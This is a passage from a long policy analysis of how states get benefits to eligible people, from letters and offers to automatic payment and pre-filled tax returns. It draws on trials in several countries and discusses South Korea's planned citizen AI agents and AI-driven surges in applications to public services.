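Lee's review of four cases in which family members died, from causes including suicide and neglect, is more persuasive. Debt, illness and the burden of care recur across the cases. The family in Suwon had not registered its residence, so an automatic payment might well have missed it. Lee adds that few of the people the state's crisis searches identify go on to receive basic living support. Looser rules would probably help such households more than a better trigger would, though a government could do both.

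### The right to be let alone

An older argument for waiting is that people have a right to be let alone, however good the registers are. The American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis took the phrase "the right to be let alone" from the judge Thomas Cooley and used it in *The Right to Privacy* (1890) to object to newspapers that printed gossip and photographs. In 1928 Brandeis, by then a Supreme Court justice, applied the phrase to the state in his dissent in *Olmstead v. United States*, a case about federal agents who had tapped a bootlegger's telephone lines. He warned that people should guard their liberty most carefully when the government means well, because they are already alert to rulers who mean harm.

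An office that searches for people it could help is at least close to the sort of well-meaning government he had in mind. On this view, an application is a kind of permission. The citizen decides when officials may open a file, and someone who would rather manage alone never has to explain why. Lee adds that repeated checks on the whole population would probably raise administrative costs and privacy risks.

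Warren and Brandeis were not writing about benefits. A wiretap collects new information, while a register check reuses what the state already has. Applying for benefits also exposes people. South Koreans who want basic living support, for example, have to open their finances to officials. Waiting for applications therefore mostly protects people who never need to apply.

### An agent on the citizen's side

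If citizens had their own agents, they would still have to apply, but the agent could do most of the work. The person gives it access to payslips, a lease and letters from the office. It compares them with the rules, reports what the person seems to be owed and, if the person agrees, files the claim and tracks the deadlines. The agent can take as much initiative as its user likes, while the state sees only the claims it receives. The agent may also have information that no register holds, such as who actually lives in the flat.

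*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes burdens that such agents could reduce, including finding out what exists, assembling documents, and the emotional toll of repeatedly explaining the same case to different officials.

Websites are one obstacle to proactive agents. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) tested whether chatbots could describe public services in 166 countries and whether agents could reach one of them, a birth certificate or, failing that, a passport. In every country, the chatbots scored higher on average than the agents. The two scores measure different things, and newer models may have narrowed the gap since the final run in March 2026. But some of the barriers are unstable links and blocks on automated visitors, which a better model does not remove.

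It is harder for an agent to prove that it has authority to act for someone. South Korean telecoms companies now limit what their call centres will do for AI agents that phone on a customer's behalf. A human representative can show a power of attorney and an identity card, but companies have no clear way to check what a customer has authorised an agent to do (안, 2026, *고객님, AI세요?*). When a request needs an identity check, they call the customer back. The South Korean government is considering a legal definition of AI agents. Until offices can verify an agent's authority, its user will have to take over when the claim becomes binding, which may be the right point for a person to step in anyway.

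### Whom the agent works for

South Korea is about to try this nationally, with companies running the agents. Its "AI for All" service starts on 15 December 2026, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). Groups led by the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which runs the messenger KakaoTalk, will operate it. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026) reports that their services will include general chatbots and agents connected to government systems.

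The government chose the three groups from six applicants. It is lending them 512 Nvidia processors this year and plans to help pay for the service from 2027, according to *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작* (안 and 정, 2026).

The companies differ on how much the agent should do:

- SK Telecom plans to issue 83 kinds of certificate through Government24, the state's service portal. It also wants its agent to handle public service applications by phone and text, for people who struggle with apps, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*.
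- KT is more cautious. Its agent will first explain whether a support scheme applies to the user and link to the official page. It will give guidance on the form but largely avoid entering personal data, as 안 (2026), in *여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지*, reports.
- Kakao wants to go furthest. In an interview with 정 (2026), in *카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구*, a Kakao vice-president described telling older people about a public benefit and then carrying out the application too.

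So the choice between a notice, an offer and an action comes back on the citizen's side, except that a company now makes it.

Citizens would need such an agent to be loyal to them, much as a lawyer is to a client. Legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that companies holding people's data should owe them similar duties. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's duties to its shareholders can conflict with its duties to its users. In South Korea, the agents' operators also have to please the government.

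An agent that looks for benefits learns about illness, debts and family quarrels, and a loyal agent would have to keep this information private. SK Telecom plans to use records of users' check-ups, treatment and prescriptions. President Lee Jae-myung has suggested a "data dividend", which would reward users for sharing records of how they use AI. This would tempt poor users most, and their records would probably be among the most revealing.

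It would also have to put the user's interests ahead of those of its operator's partners. Kakao's group includes Shinhan Bank, and its trademark filing covers financial advice and bill payments, according to *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026). If a user can't pay the rent, a loyal agent should mention emergency support before a loan.

Perhaps the best test of an agent's loyalty to a user is whether it would help them appeal against the government that pays for it. A loyal agent that notices undeclared income should still explain the rules and refuse to file a false claim. But if it also reported the user, it would become another way for the state to search people's records.

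The rules for these agents are unfinished. In mid-November the government still had no common standard for how much public data the companies' agents could access, according to *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시* (이, 2026). Experts were also asking whether the company or the public office would be responsible for an application the user never intended. Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the privacy commission, said in September that one-time consent is not enough and that organisations must be able to prove they use an agent's powers properly.

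### When applying becomes easy

Agents that make it easier to apply will bring in more applications. Schmitz and colleagues use "flooding" to describe a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains a public service. They searched for cases in 12 countries using language models with human checks, starting from 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, demand had changed, and officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. That left 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions, including nine cases in benefits and social protection.

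Schmitz and colleagues say their study cannot show that AI caused the surges. Some surges began before ChatGPT appeared, and offices with backlogs have some reason to blame AI. In nearly all the cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest by hand, so the cases are only a mild preview of agents that file claims themselves.

Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Claimants there now challenge refusals more often, and nothing suggests that they win a larger share of cases. But if the success rate held steady while the caseload grew by half, many people must previously have accepted refusals that a court would have overturned, and more people would now be getting the benefits they are owed.

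Services that offer money and have relied on complicated procedures to limit claims, such as courts and tax refunds, are most at risk. Means-tested benefits with long forms seem to be at risk too, while child benefit is safer because nobody can claim twice for the same child. Budgets are also at risk. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so full take-up would force the government to find more money or cut entitlements. Automatic payment would cause the same problem.

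Governments can respond quickly by making it harder to apply. They added some friction in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities used IP addresses to block submissions to a public consultation. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications, but an office can still require an in-person appointment or close its online form.

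Such measures deter poor people and people who are less comfortable online more than others. They may also be ineffective, because better agents will get past some of the barriers while people who apply by hand still face all of them. Structured forms and digital identity checks would do less harm, but they take years to build. The study's list of remedies also includes paying some benefits without an application, which would prevent a flood of claims for those benefits. That remedy conflicts with the view that the state should wait for citizens to ask.

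### Who gets the better agent

The most capable agents cost money, so wealthier people could end up with better advocates, as they already do with lawyers and accountants. "AI for All" is free, which partly addresses this. The science minister said it would be almost 90 percent as good as some foreign companies' paid services, but a service that is 90 percent as good on a general measure could still be much worse at handling a disputed disability claim.

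Many people will have no agent. Kakao hopes for 10 million monthly users by the end of 2027, in a country of 51 million. In a survey of 1,000 South Koreans that 이 reports, 38.6 percent wanted the service to help them find and apply for government support. The survey covered only people aged 20 to 59, so it left out the pensioners who may need that help most. SK Telecom's phone service could reach some of them. But someone too ill or isolated to contact the welfare office may not call an AI agent either, and a state that waits for an application would not hear from them.

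## Does automatic action reach people whom letters and offers miss?

Estonia's offers of family benefits could bring money to at most 3 percent of parents, because the other 97 percent already applied. A much larger share of eligible people miss out on means-tested benefits. *Pension Credit 'Invitation to Claim' Trial* (Yates, Gifford and colleagues, 2024) reports that 63 percent of British households entitled to Pension Credit, which tops up a low income in old age, received it in the year to March 2022. Up to 880,000 households missed out on an average of about £2,200 a year each. Age UK's *Can combining Pension Credit and Housing Benefit help tackle pensioner poverty?* reports an estimate of 820,000 households for 2023/24.

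### How to count people who don't claim

Offices can count the people they pay, but they have to estimate how many others qualify. For Pension Credit, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this by combining benefit records with a household survey of people's income and savings. The survey covers less than 0.1 percent of pensioners, so DWP can use it to estimate a national total but not to list the people it could write to.

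Estimates of non-take-up vary a lot between benefits. In April 2026 a Dutch minister told the lower house of parliament that non-take-up was 37 percent for general assistance and 30 percent for the supplement for poor pensioners. For the Toeslagenwet, which tops up other benefits to the subsistence minimum, the estimate was 33 to 68 percent. In the United States, about one in five households entitled to the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, do not claim it, and among the poorest it may be one in two. Take-up can also vary by region. DWP reported in October 2025 that Pension Credit take-up was 71 percent in the North East of England and 55 percent in the South West.

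Some of this variation comes from the benefits themselves, since people are more likely to know about child benefit than about a top-up with complicated rules. Some of it comes from the data. In 2023 DWP used Housing Benefit records to find pensioners who seemed to be missing out on Pension Credit, and wrote to 2,409 households. About two-thirds of them were not entitled or already had the benefit through a partner. The records left out some partners' state pensions, some occupational pensions and income from certain other benefits. An estimate of non-take-up made from the same list would have counted about three households for every one that was missing out. DWP also found entitled households that the original list had missed when it corrected its criteria.

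### Letters and text messages

A notice works best when the only obstacle is that people haven't heard of the benefit. Even people who know about the earned income tax credit (EITC) have to file a tax return to claim it, which many of the poorest households otherwise don't need to do. *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six randomised trials in California in 2018 and 2019, with about a million households. Because people who don't claim rarely appear in tax records, the researchers took most of their sample from a marketing firm's database and the rest from the state's food assistance rolls.

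Most households in the treatment groups got a single letter or text, and the control groups got nothing. The researchers varied whether the message came from the tax agency or a charity, looked formal, gave an amount, and listed a place to get free help. No version of the message had a measurable effect on claims. In the three largest trials, the researchers could rule out a gain of even half a percentage point.

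People did read the messages, and about 10 percent of those who got a text with a tracked link clicked it. The rate was highest when the text gave a personal estimate of the credit. Linos and colleagues conclude that filing a tax return was too big a hurdle for any message to overcome.

During the pandemic, claiming was easier and the sums were larger. *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about stimulus payments and an expanded child tax credit on 542,804 people in California. An average household with children could get more than $3,000. For most of the trials, people could claim through a simplified website. In the week after an email, 2.4 percent of recipients filed through the site, compared with 0.4 percent of those whose email was due later. Recorded phone messages added only 0.14 percentage points. These are large relative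 gains, and an email costs a fraction of a cent, so the messages were well worth sending. But about 98 in 100 people who got the email didn't file through the site that week. The trial did not count claims made in other ways, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

DWP's letters about Pension Credit did much better. Of the 2,409 households, 11.1 percent claimed successfully within about four months, compared with 2.3 percent of similar households elsewhere. Among the 708 that seemed entitled, the figures were 27.5 and 4.6 percent. DWP chose which ten areas got the letters, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized trial, but the gap is too wide for differences between areas to explain much of it. These pensioners already received Housing Benefit, which is means-tested, so claiming another benefit was probably a familiar task.

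### Help with the claim

In *Take-up and Targeting* (2019), Finkelstein and Notowidigdo randomly assigned 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania, who were probably entitled to food assistance but didn't receive it, to get nothing, a notice, or a notice with an offer of help applying. Staff at Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit organisation, helped people fill in the application over the phone. Nine months later, 6 percent of those who got nothing were receiving food assistance, compared with 11 percent of those who got only the notice and 18 percent of those who also got the offer of help. Benefits Data Trust's *SNAP Take-up and Targeting* puts the average benefit at about $1,300 a year.

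Both approaches tended to bring in people who were better off. Those who responded got smaller benefits and were less sick than people who enrolled without prompting. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think needier people face greater obstacles, which would support the claim that letters and offers miss the people who need help most.

In the last of the pandemic trials, California offered help more insistently by phoning people, but the calls produced no significant increase in claims over a hotline number alone. The state sent one group the number, asked another to reply "yes" if they wanted a call, and told a third that a call was coming unless they refused it. Fewer than 1 percent asked for a call. Staff could ring only about half of the people who hadn't refused, and spoke to 8.8 percent of the households they rang. The calls raised the cost of each additional claim from $142 to $1,057.

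The calls initiated contact, but families still had to make the claim themselves. Automatic payment removes that step, so the failure of the calls is little evidence of whether automatic payment would work. The failure is relevant to AI agents that might make such calls more cheaply, because they would still have to get people to pick up the phone.

Massachusetts has tested something closer to an offer. *Reducing Administrative Barriers Increases Take-up of Subsidized Health Insurance Coverage*, by Ericson, Layton and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with the state's health insurance marketplace in which some people could enrol by ticking a box on a form. According to the published version, as quoted in Anderson's *Admin burden and cash barriers* (2025), this raised enrolment by 10.5 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for a personalised reminder and 4.3 percent for a generic one. These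 are relative increases, so if 20 percent of a group would have enrolled anyway, the form would raise that to about 22 percent. The gain came mainly from people who qualified for free plans and had no payments to set up, so the offer worked best when accepting it completed enrolment.

### Paying people who had not claimed

In November 2010 the UK Department for Work and Pensions began paying Pension Credit to people who had not claimed it. Officials had linked benefit and tax records to find about 1.2 million people who seemed entitled, and drew 2,000 at random. After removing those who had died or recently claimed, they wrote to the rest and paid 1,838 of them an estimated amount for 12 weeks. *Quantitative Evaluation of the Pension Credit Payment Study* (Radford 2012) reports that only 17 people opted out. The department referred another random 2,000 to its home-visiting service and did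 nothing special for everyone else.

DWP wanted to know whether people would claim once they had seen the money. By the end of August 2011, five months after the study ended, 8.6 percent of the payment group had claimed successfully, compared with 13.1 percent of the visits group and 2.9 percent of the people left alone. Only about half of the visits group had received a visit.

Radford puts the cost of each successful claim at £3,800 in the payment group and £600 in the visits group. The £3,800 consists entirely of the benefit, because Radford divides the £652,800 the department paid out by the 171 people who later claimed. If the pensioners were entitled to this money, paying it was the purpose of the scheme rather than an overhead, and the higher figure doesn't by itself make payment a poor idea.

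While the study's payments lasted, they reached 92 percent of the sample, far more than any letter, call or visit has reached. When they stopped, about nine in ten people went back to getting nothing. The first result therefore supports automatic payment only if the scheme keeps paying, and DWP had already concluded that it couldn't pay Pension Credit accurately without a claim, because the rules require so much financial detail from each person.

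The accuracy of the estimates matters a lot here, but Radford's figures give only limited evidence of it. About 1.8 percent of the payment group made claims that failed or were still in progress, so at least four in five decided claims succeeded. But people who doubted they were entitled probably claimed less often, so the share entitled among everyone paid may have been lower.

*Evaluation of the Pension Credit payment study*, by Radford, Holland and colleagues, describes interviews with 40 of those paid that help to explain why so few claimed. Some still believed they weren't entitled after the government had paid them for 12 weeks. Others forgot, didn't know how to claim, or had bad memories of the benefits system. Some worried that they would have to give the money back if the office later decided it had made a mistake. The study had promised that nobody would have to repay anything,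 so being paid without a claim was safer for them.

### When Massachusetts stopped enrolling people

The best evidence on people who don't respond comes from a policy that Massachusetts ended. Between 2007 and 2013, the state ran a health insurance programme that was free for people below the poverty line. Applicants filled in a six-page form, and the state sent those it approved a letter asking them to choose one of several free plans by phone, post or online. At first, if they didn't answer within 14 days, the state chose a plan for them. In 2010 it stopped doing this to save money, and people who didn't answer got no insurance.

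Shepard and Wagner (2022), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, compared enrolment among poorer people, before and after the state stopped enrolling them automatically, with enrolment among people on slightly higher incomes, whom the state had generally not enrolled automatically. New enrolment in the poorer group fell by 33 percent at once and stayed down. The fall almost exactly matched the third of new members who had previously joined by doing nothing. When the state brought automatic enrolment back for three months, new enrolment recovered, and then it fell again.

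The change came close to replacing automatic action, which people could refuse, with an offer. The benefit and the applicants stayed the same. Shepard and Wagner attribute the dropout mostly to inattention and forgetting. The people who dropped out don't seem to have been refusing insurance, since fewer than 4 percent had other cover and all of them had filled in a six-page form to get this one. They hadn't been counting on the state to choose for them either, since they didn't start choosing plans when it stopped.

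Those who lost out were poorer than the people who chose a plan, and more of them lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. They were also younger and healthier, and their medical costs were 44 percent lower. An old argument in economics for making people apply is that a small hassle screens out those who need the help least. Shepard and Wagner estimate that the third who did not choose a plan did value insurance less. But these people also cost less to insure, so the hassle saved little money for each person it shut out.

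Whether a hassle improves the use of public money depends on how strongly people's cost to the state rises with the value they place on the benefit. Shepard and Wagner measure this as β = ρ × σC / σV, where σC and σV are the spreads of cost and value across people and ρ is the correlation between them. If β is 1.2 and the people who get through the hassle value insurance at $100 a month more than those who don't, they also cost about $120 a month more, so the state is worse off for having screened. Shepard and Wagner find that β was often above 1 in Massachusetts. The result applies best to insurance. A fixed cash benefit costs the same for everyone, so the old argument has more force there.

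The main limit of this evidence is that everyone studied had already applied, often with help from a social worker or hospital staff. People who have never contacted an office might well ignore an offer more often.

### Of a thousand people who don't claim

Suppose 1,000 people seem to be entitled to a benefit and aren't receiving it. The table applies the rates from the trials to them.

| What the state does | Trial | People who get the benefit | If the state does nothing |
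|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about a tax credit | Linos and colleagues | 24 | 24 |
| Notice about food assistance | Finkelstein and Notowidigdo | 110 | 60 |
| Notice with help by phone | Finkelstein and Notowidigdo | 180 | 60 |
| Referral for a home visit about Pension Credit | Radford | 131 | 29 |
| Letter and reminder about Pension Credit | Yates and colleagues | 275 | 46 |
| Pension Credit without a claim, for 12 weeks | Radford | 919 during the payments, 86 afterwards | 29 |

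Massachusetts doesn't fit in the table, because its 1,000 people would already have applied. An offer would have enrolled about 670 of them, and automatic enrolment nearly all.

The rows differ in more than how much initiative the state took. Filing a tax return is harder than making a phone call. The pensioners who claimed after DWP's letters in 2023 got an average of £46 a week, whereas half of those in the 2010 study had an estimated entitlement of £18 or less, so people who replied to the 2023 letters stood to gain more. The trials also ran for different lengths of time, and their samples included people who weren't entitled. The tax credit row, for example, comes from households that hadn't filed a return for three years, some of which had no credit to claim.

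People's willingness to claim also changes. In 2024 Britain took the Winter Fuel Payment away from most pensioners who weren't on Pension Credit. According to Age UK, Pension Credit awards between July 2024 and May 2025 were 57 percent higher than in the same period a year earlier. Some pensioners who had ignored the benefit for years evidently claimed it once it was worth more and in the news.

The biggest problem with the table is that it starts with people the state has already found. DWP's Housing Benefit records picked out about one in six of the pensioners missing Pension Credit. The department estimated that writing to everyone it could identify with its improved criteria would lead to between 32,000 and 41,000 successful claims. About 880,000 households don't claim, so that is 36 to 47 in every 1,000. The same projection implies that DWP could identify about 130 in every 1,000. Paying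 those 130 automatically would reach about three times as many households as writing to them, but would still miss the other 870.

The Dutch government expects even less from its notices. A bill now before parliament would let offices share data so that they can tell people about general assistance and help them apply. The minister forecasts that 2.5 percent of those not claiming it would start to. In spring 2026 the government planned to drop this part of the bill to save up to 30 million euros a year, and reversed course only after finding the money in another benefit. Massachusetts ended automatic enrolment, also to save money. Governments seem to believe that reaching people works, since they cut it when they need to spend less.

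### People the records leave out

Automatic payments can miss the poorest people. During the pandemic, the US government automatically sent stimulus payments to families who had filed a tax return the year before. Families who earned too little to have to file risked getting nothing. About a quarter of Californians on food assistance or cash welfare were at risk, according to earlier research that Linos and colleagues cite. In their own sample, nearly 90 percent of the households that later got a refund had no earnings in 2020.

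The families were missing from the federal tax records that triggered the payment, but California's welfare department had their names and phone numbers. Linking the two sets of records would have found many of these families, so some people who seem to be outside the system are in another office's files.

Other gaps are harder to close:

- **No account.** DWP's payment study included only people whose state pension went into a bank or Post Office account. Anyone without one was left out before the sample was drawn, so the 92 percent says nothing about them.
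- **No fixed address.** In Massachusetts, people with signs of an unstable address were more likely not to answer the letter. Automatic enrolment covered them anyway, but someone who never gets the letter may not know they are insured.
- **Income the state can't see.** To decide whom to text in some of the tax credit trials, Linos and colleagues estimated each family's credit from payroll records, and had to assume that nobody had income from self-employment. A cleaner who worked only for private households would have appeared to earn nothing, and so would never have got the text.

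That sort of guess is good enough for choosing whom to text, because the worst outcome is a wasted message, but it is a much weaker basis for a payment. An AI agent could get some of the missing facts by asking people, provided they answered.

Finding people also achieves little if the rules then exclude them. According to Lee, only 4.3 percent of the people that South Korea's crisis searches identified between 2016 and 2021 later received basic living support.

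### A trial worth running

Automatic action does reach people whom offers miss when the state has already established their entitlement. Massachusetts lost a third of its new members by asking for one more answer, and anyone who prefers offers has to justify that loss or find an effective way to follow up with people who don't respond. For people whom the state only suspects of being entitled, the measured advantage is also large, but the evidence is a 12-week study of payments whose accuracy nobody fully checked. Waiting for people to apply does worst in nearly every comparison. Between 3 and 6 percent of the British pensioners and older Pennsylvanians whom the state left alone got the benefit within four to nine months.

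None of these trials compares the positions directly. A direct comparison would need a single benefit and a group of people whom officials had checked and found entitled to it. Officials would randomly assign them to get nothing new, a letter, a completed claim that they only have to approve, or payments that continue until they refuse. They would then follow everyone for at least a year and record how many people got the money, how many turned it down and how many payments were wrong. They would also need to record how many people they couldn't find, since most of these trials leave them out from the start.

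South Korea could run something like this when its pension changes take effect in 2027, for example by starting in some districts before others.

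## What people do with a tax return the state has filled in

Tax offices have sent people partly completed returns for more than thirty years, so they know far more than benefit offices do about how citizens treat a form the state has drafted. More than 45 countries now fill in at least part of the personal income tax return, according to an OECD count cited in *Automatic Tax Filing* (Goodman, Lim and colleagues, 2022). The benefit trials mostly measured whether people responded, while the tax studies also cover which figures people change and what they forget to add.

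### How the tax office fills in a return

Suppose a nurse works for one hospital and has a savings account. The hospital reports her wages and the tax it withheld, and the bank reports her interest. The tax office matches both reports to her tax number, copies her marital status and children from last year's return, and works out her tax.

The tax office can fill in a figure only if someone other than the taxpayer knows it and has to report it. Usually nobody reports what she spends on driving to work, or the cash she earns looking after a neighbour's mother. If she has had a baby since last year, the household details copied from last year's return are also wrong.

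Goodman and colleagues tested how well such reports could fill in a tax return in the United States, where the federal government doesn't send out drafts. They took a sample of 358,800 returns for 2019, weighted to represent all 157 million. For each one, they built the draft that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could have made from that year's reports and the previous year's return, then compared it with what the taxpayer had filed.

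By one measure, 42 percent of the drafts were right, meaning the tax was within $100 of the filed amount. By another measure, which looked for 22 situations that would make a draft wrong, 48 percent were right. The most common problem, affecting 17 percent of taxpayers, was self-employment income that didn't match the reports. Another 11 percent listed deductions for expenses such as gifts to charity, which the IRS mostly can't see.

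The drafts worked best for poorer people, whose finances tend to be simpler. But even among single people with no dependents who made under $100,000, all of it from wages, about one in five drafts failed, mostly because the wages on the return differed from what the employer reported.

Some of those failures were probably taxpayers' mistakes, since the study treated the filed return as correct. Random audits from 2014 suggest that the employer's figure was right in about 47 percent of wage mismatches. Adjusting for this would raise the success rate in the simplest group from 81 to 86 percent.

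When the drafts got the tax wrong, they were too high in about two-thirds of cases, with a median gap of $1,700. Someone who accepted a draft that was too high without checking it would have overpaid.

### When silence accepts the draft

In some places, such as Estonia, a draft return counts only once the taxpayer approves it. From 2003 to 2005, California mailed completed state returns to about 50,000 people a year in a pilot called ReadyReturn. Only a fifth of them used the returns, but those who did were very satisfied. The state expanded the programme every year until 2013 and then ended it.

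In some countries the draft stands unless the taxpayer changes it. Denmark's tax agency issues each taxpayer an annual statement, which becomes final if they do nothing. Since 2020 France has had a similar rule for households whose figures the tax office considers complete. Finland's version, which began in 1995, gave people from late May until mid-June to send corrections, after which the tax office applied its own figures.

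The German state of Hesse has begun sending some taxpayers a proposed assessment that they didn't ask for. About 75 percent of them agreed with it, according to the Hessisches Ministerium der Finanzen's *Pressekonferenz zum OFD-Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), and the state expects to reach about 500,000 people in 2026. If people had to write back to agree, 75 percent is a very high response rate. If they agreed simply by not objecting, then about a quarter did object, which would suggest that many people read these proposals quite carefully.

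### Austria's automatic refund

Austria goes further for employees and pensioners. Employers deduct tax each month as though the person will earn the same amount all year, so anyone who works for only part of the year usually pays too much. People used to have to apply for a refund, but since 2017 the tax office has refunded many of them without an application.

Austria's tax office assesses a person's tax without an application if they haven't filed by 30 June of the following year, seem to have had only wages or a pension, and are due a refund (oesterreich.gv.at, *Employee assessment without application ("automatic tax equalisation")*). It leaves out people it expects to file for themselves because they have expenses to claim. If someone still hasn't filed two years after the tax year ends, the office makes the assessment anyway, as long as the refund would be at least 5 euros.

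People who qualify for the first time get a notice showing the bank account the office has on file. They have four weeks to correct it or decline. Anyone who later finds they could have claimed more can file a return within five years of the tax year, and the office then replaces its own assessment with one based on that return.

This system is well designed for acting on people's behalf while letting them refuse. The office acts on its own only when it owes the person money, much as the Greens proposed for German child benefit, and someone who missed the notice can still reverse the result years later.

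According to Statistik Austria's *Arbeitnehmerveranlagung Berichtsjahr 2023* (2026), Austria's tax office carried out 1,605,508 assessments this way for 2023, 32.1 percent of the total. The share was 53.4 percent among pensioners and 23.2 percent among employees.

Another 229,198 people with taxable pay of at most 11,693 euros had tax to reclaim but no assessment. Statistik Austria suggests that they may not have applied yet. Some have probably received their money since, because the data date from October 2025, before the two-year deadline for 2023 fell at the end of the year.

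The Austrian news site VOL.AT reports in *378 € gifted by the state* that the average automatic refund for 2023 was 378.80 euros and that people who file for themselves get 500 to 600 euros more. It concludes that many people lose money by not filing. The gap doesn't show that, because people with large expenses have the most reason to file. Some people who wait for the automatic refund must be losing money, but a comparison of averages doesn't show how many.

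### Claims that the draft leaves out

Finland provides better evidence because it introduced drafts in some places before others. In *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance* (2016), Kotakorpi and Laamanen used tax records from 1993 to 1997 for about a million people. The tax offices' rules for choosing who got a draft differed between municipalities, so the researchers could compare people who got one with similar people elsewhere who still had to fill in a whole return. They measured how each group's returns changed from year to year.

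The drafts contained wages and, from 1997, mortgage interest. They left out deductions such as the cost of travelling to work. Among people who got a draft, the number claiming the deductions it left out fell by more than a quarter. Claims for mortgage interest rose once it was on the draft, though by less. The share of people reporting other income that the draft lacked, such as rent, fell by 1.3 percentage points, from 9.4 percent before the change.

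Kotakorpi and Laamanen explain the fall in claims partly through the trouble of dealing with a return at all. Call that trouble *K*, and suppose that each extra item *i* brings a benefit *bᵢ* and takes effort *kᵢ* to report. A person who has to file anyway adds every item for which *bᵢ* > *kᵢ*. A person with a draft has to open the instructions first, and does so only if the items are worth it together:

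Σ(*bᵢ* − *kᵢ*) > *K*

If a taxpayer finds opening the instructions as much trouble as losing 30 euros, and has a single deduction worth 20 euros after the effort of claiming it, they will claim it on a blank return, where they have to open the instructions anyway, but skip it on a draft. They lose 20 euros by skipping it but save 30 euros' worth of trouble, so they are better off with the draft.

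The other explanation is that people learn which deductions exist by going through a full return. Those who get a draft may never find out, and could lose several hundred euros without having decided anything. Both explanations predict fewer claims, so we can't tell from the fall alone which matters more. Some of the missing claims may also have been dishonest, though Kotakorpi and Laamanen doubt that evasion explains the whole fall.

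Total taxable income and tax paid didn't change measurably. That's reassuring for the treasury, but the totals could stay the same even if some commuters paid more and some landlords paid less.

Denmark did the opposite in 2008, when charities began reporting donations to the tax agency and the agency added the deduction to the draft return. *The use of third-party information reporting for tax deductions* (Gillitzer and Skov, 2018) found that the number of deductions claimed doubled while their total value rose by 15 percent. If the existing claims stayed about the same size, the new ones were on average about 15 percent as large. People had evidently been skipping small claims, as the Finnish model would predict.

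An earlier version of the study, *Evidence on Unclaimed Charitable Contributions from the Introduction of Third-Party Information Reporting*, also reports that many taxpayers had failed to claim their contributions year after year, though they lost little on average.

The tax agency had audited a random sample of returns before the reform and found hardly any exaggerated donations, but it didn't notice the unclaimed ones. An audit designed to catch people who pay too little can miss people who pay too much, so it may not show an office how accurate its decisions are.

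### When the draft is wrong

Researchers can't easily send real taxpayers false figures, so the evidence on errors comes mainly from experiments in which participants fill in returns and the researchers know the correct answers.

Fonseca and Grimshaw (2015) ran an experiment with British taxpayers. A correct pre-filled income figure made no difference to how honestly people reported. An incorrect one made reporting worse, and making the figure harder to edit could worsen it further. Some participants overpaid when the figure was too high, even though correcting it would have saved them money.

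*How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* describes another experiment, which compared four kinds of return. People reported most accurately when the draft was correct, less accurately when the return was blank, less accurately still when the draft set the tax too high, and least accurately when it set the tax too low. Asking people to confirm each figure helped only when the draft set the tax too high.

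Experiments have produced mixed results on whether a correct draft is better than a blank form, but they consistently show that an incorrect draft does harm. People also seem to fix errors that cost them money more often than errors in their favour, as one would expect if some are careless and others are happy to keep the money. Asking people to check the figures therefore protects them better than it protects the state.

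Real taxpayers do correct drafts. Goodman and colleagues cite a 2011 account of Spain, where over 70 percent of taxpayers received a completed return and half of those returns needed no change. The other half presumably needed changes, and the system still worked well enough for Spain to keep it. But taxpayers can correct only the errors they notice, and they can spot an overstated tax bill more easily when the error is in a wage they know than when it is in a calculation with several steps.

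### Filing for people who don't file

Pre-filled returns could do the most good for people who don't file. Goodman and colleagues estimated that 11 million Americans who didn't file for 2019 were due refunds totaling $8.3 billion. About 7.7 million of them apparently weren't required to file, and they were due an average of $390.

Of the roughly 7.9 million non-filers who seemed to have a duty to file, 4.3 million would have owed tax. A government that files for everyone it can would send bills as well as refunds, so people who fear a bill would have a reason to avoid dealing with it.

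Drafts would also miss much of the money meant for children. Only 2 percent of the non-filers who weren't required to file had listed dependents the year before, so for nearly all of them the IRS would have had no information about children to copy onto the draft.

Canada is trying this on a large scale. Its child benefit and several other payments depend on a tax return, so people on low incomes who don't file can lose benefits worth far more than a refund. In October 2025 the government announced that the Canada Revenue Agency would file for people with low incomes and simple finances, and aimed to reach up to 5.5 million of them by the 2028 tax year. Under the plan in that autumn's budget, the agency would first show people the information it holds and give them 90 days to correct it or opt out, and it could file if they didn't reply.

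Limiting the scheme to people with little or no tax to pay avoids most of the unwelcome bills. Household details will be harder to fill in, because Canadian benefits depend on whether someone has a partner and who looks after the children, which employers don't report.

The United States, by contrast, has withdrawn Direct File, a free IRS website where people could prepare and file their own federal return. About 300,000 people used it in 2025, when it was open in 25 states. That November, the IRS told the states that it wouldn't be available in 2026. The administration said that too few people had used it to justify its cost and that private companies could do the job better.

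Direct File's low use is weak evidence against drafts. The website was a better way to file a return and could import some of the data the IRS held, but people still had to hear about it, choose it over the software they already used, and answer its questions. People don't have to look for a draft that arrives unasked, like Hesse's.

### What an agent should leave blank

The drafts in these studies came from fixed rules applied to reported figures. An AI agent could fill in the boxes those rules leave blank, for example by estimating the nurse's travel costs from her home address and the hospital's. Whether it should do so depends on how often it would be right, since a wrong figure seems to be worse than an empty box.

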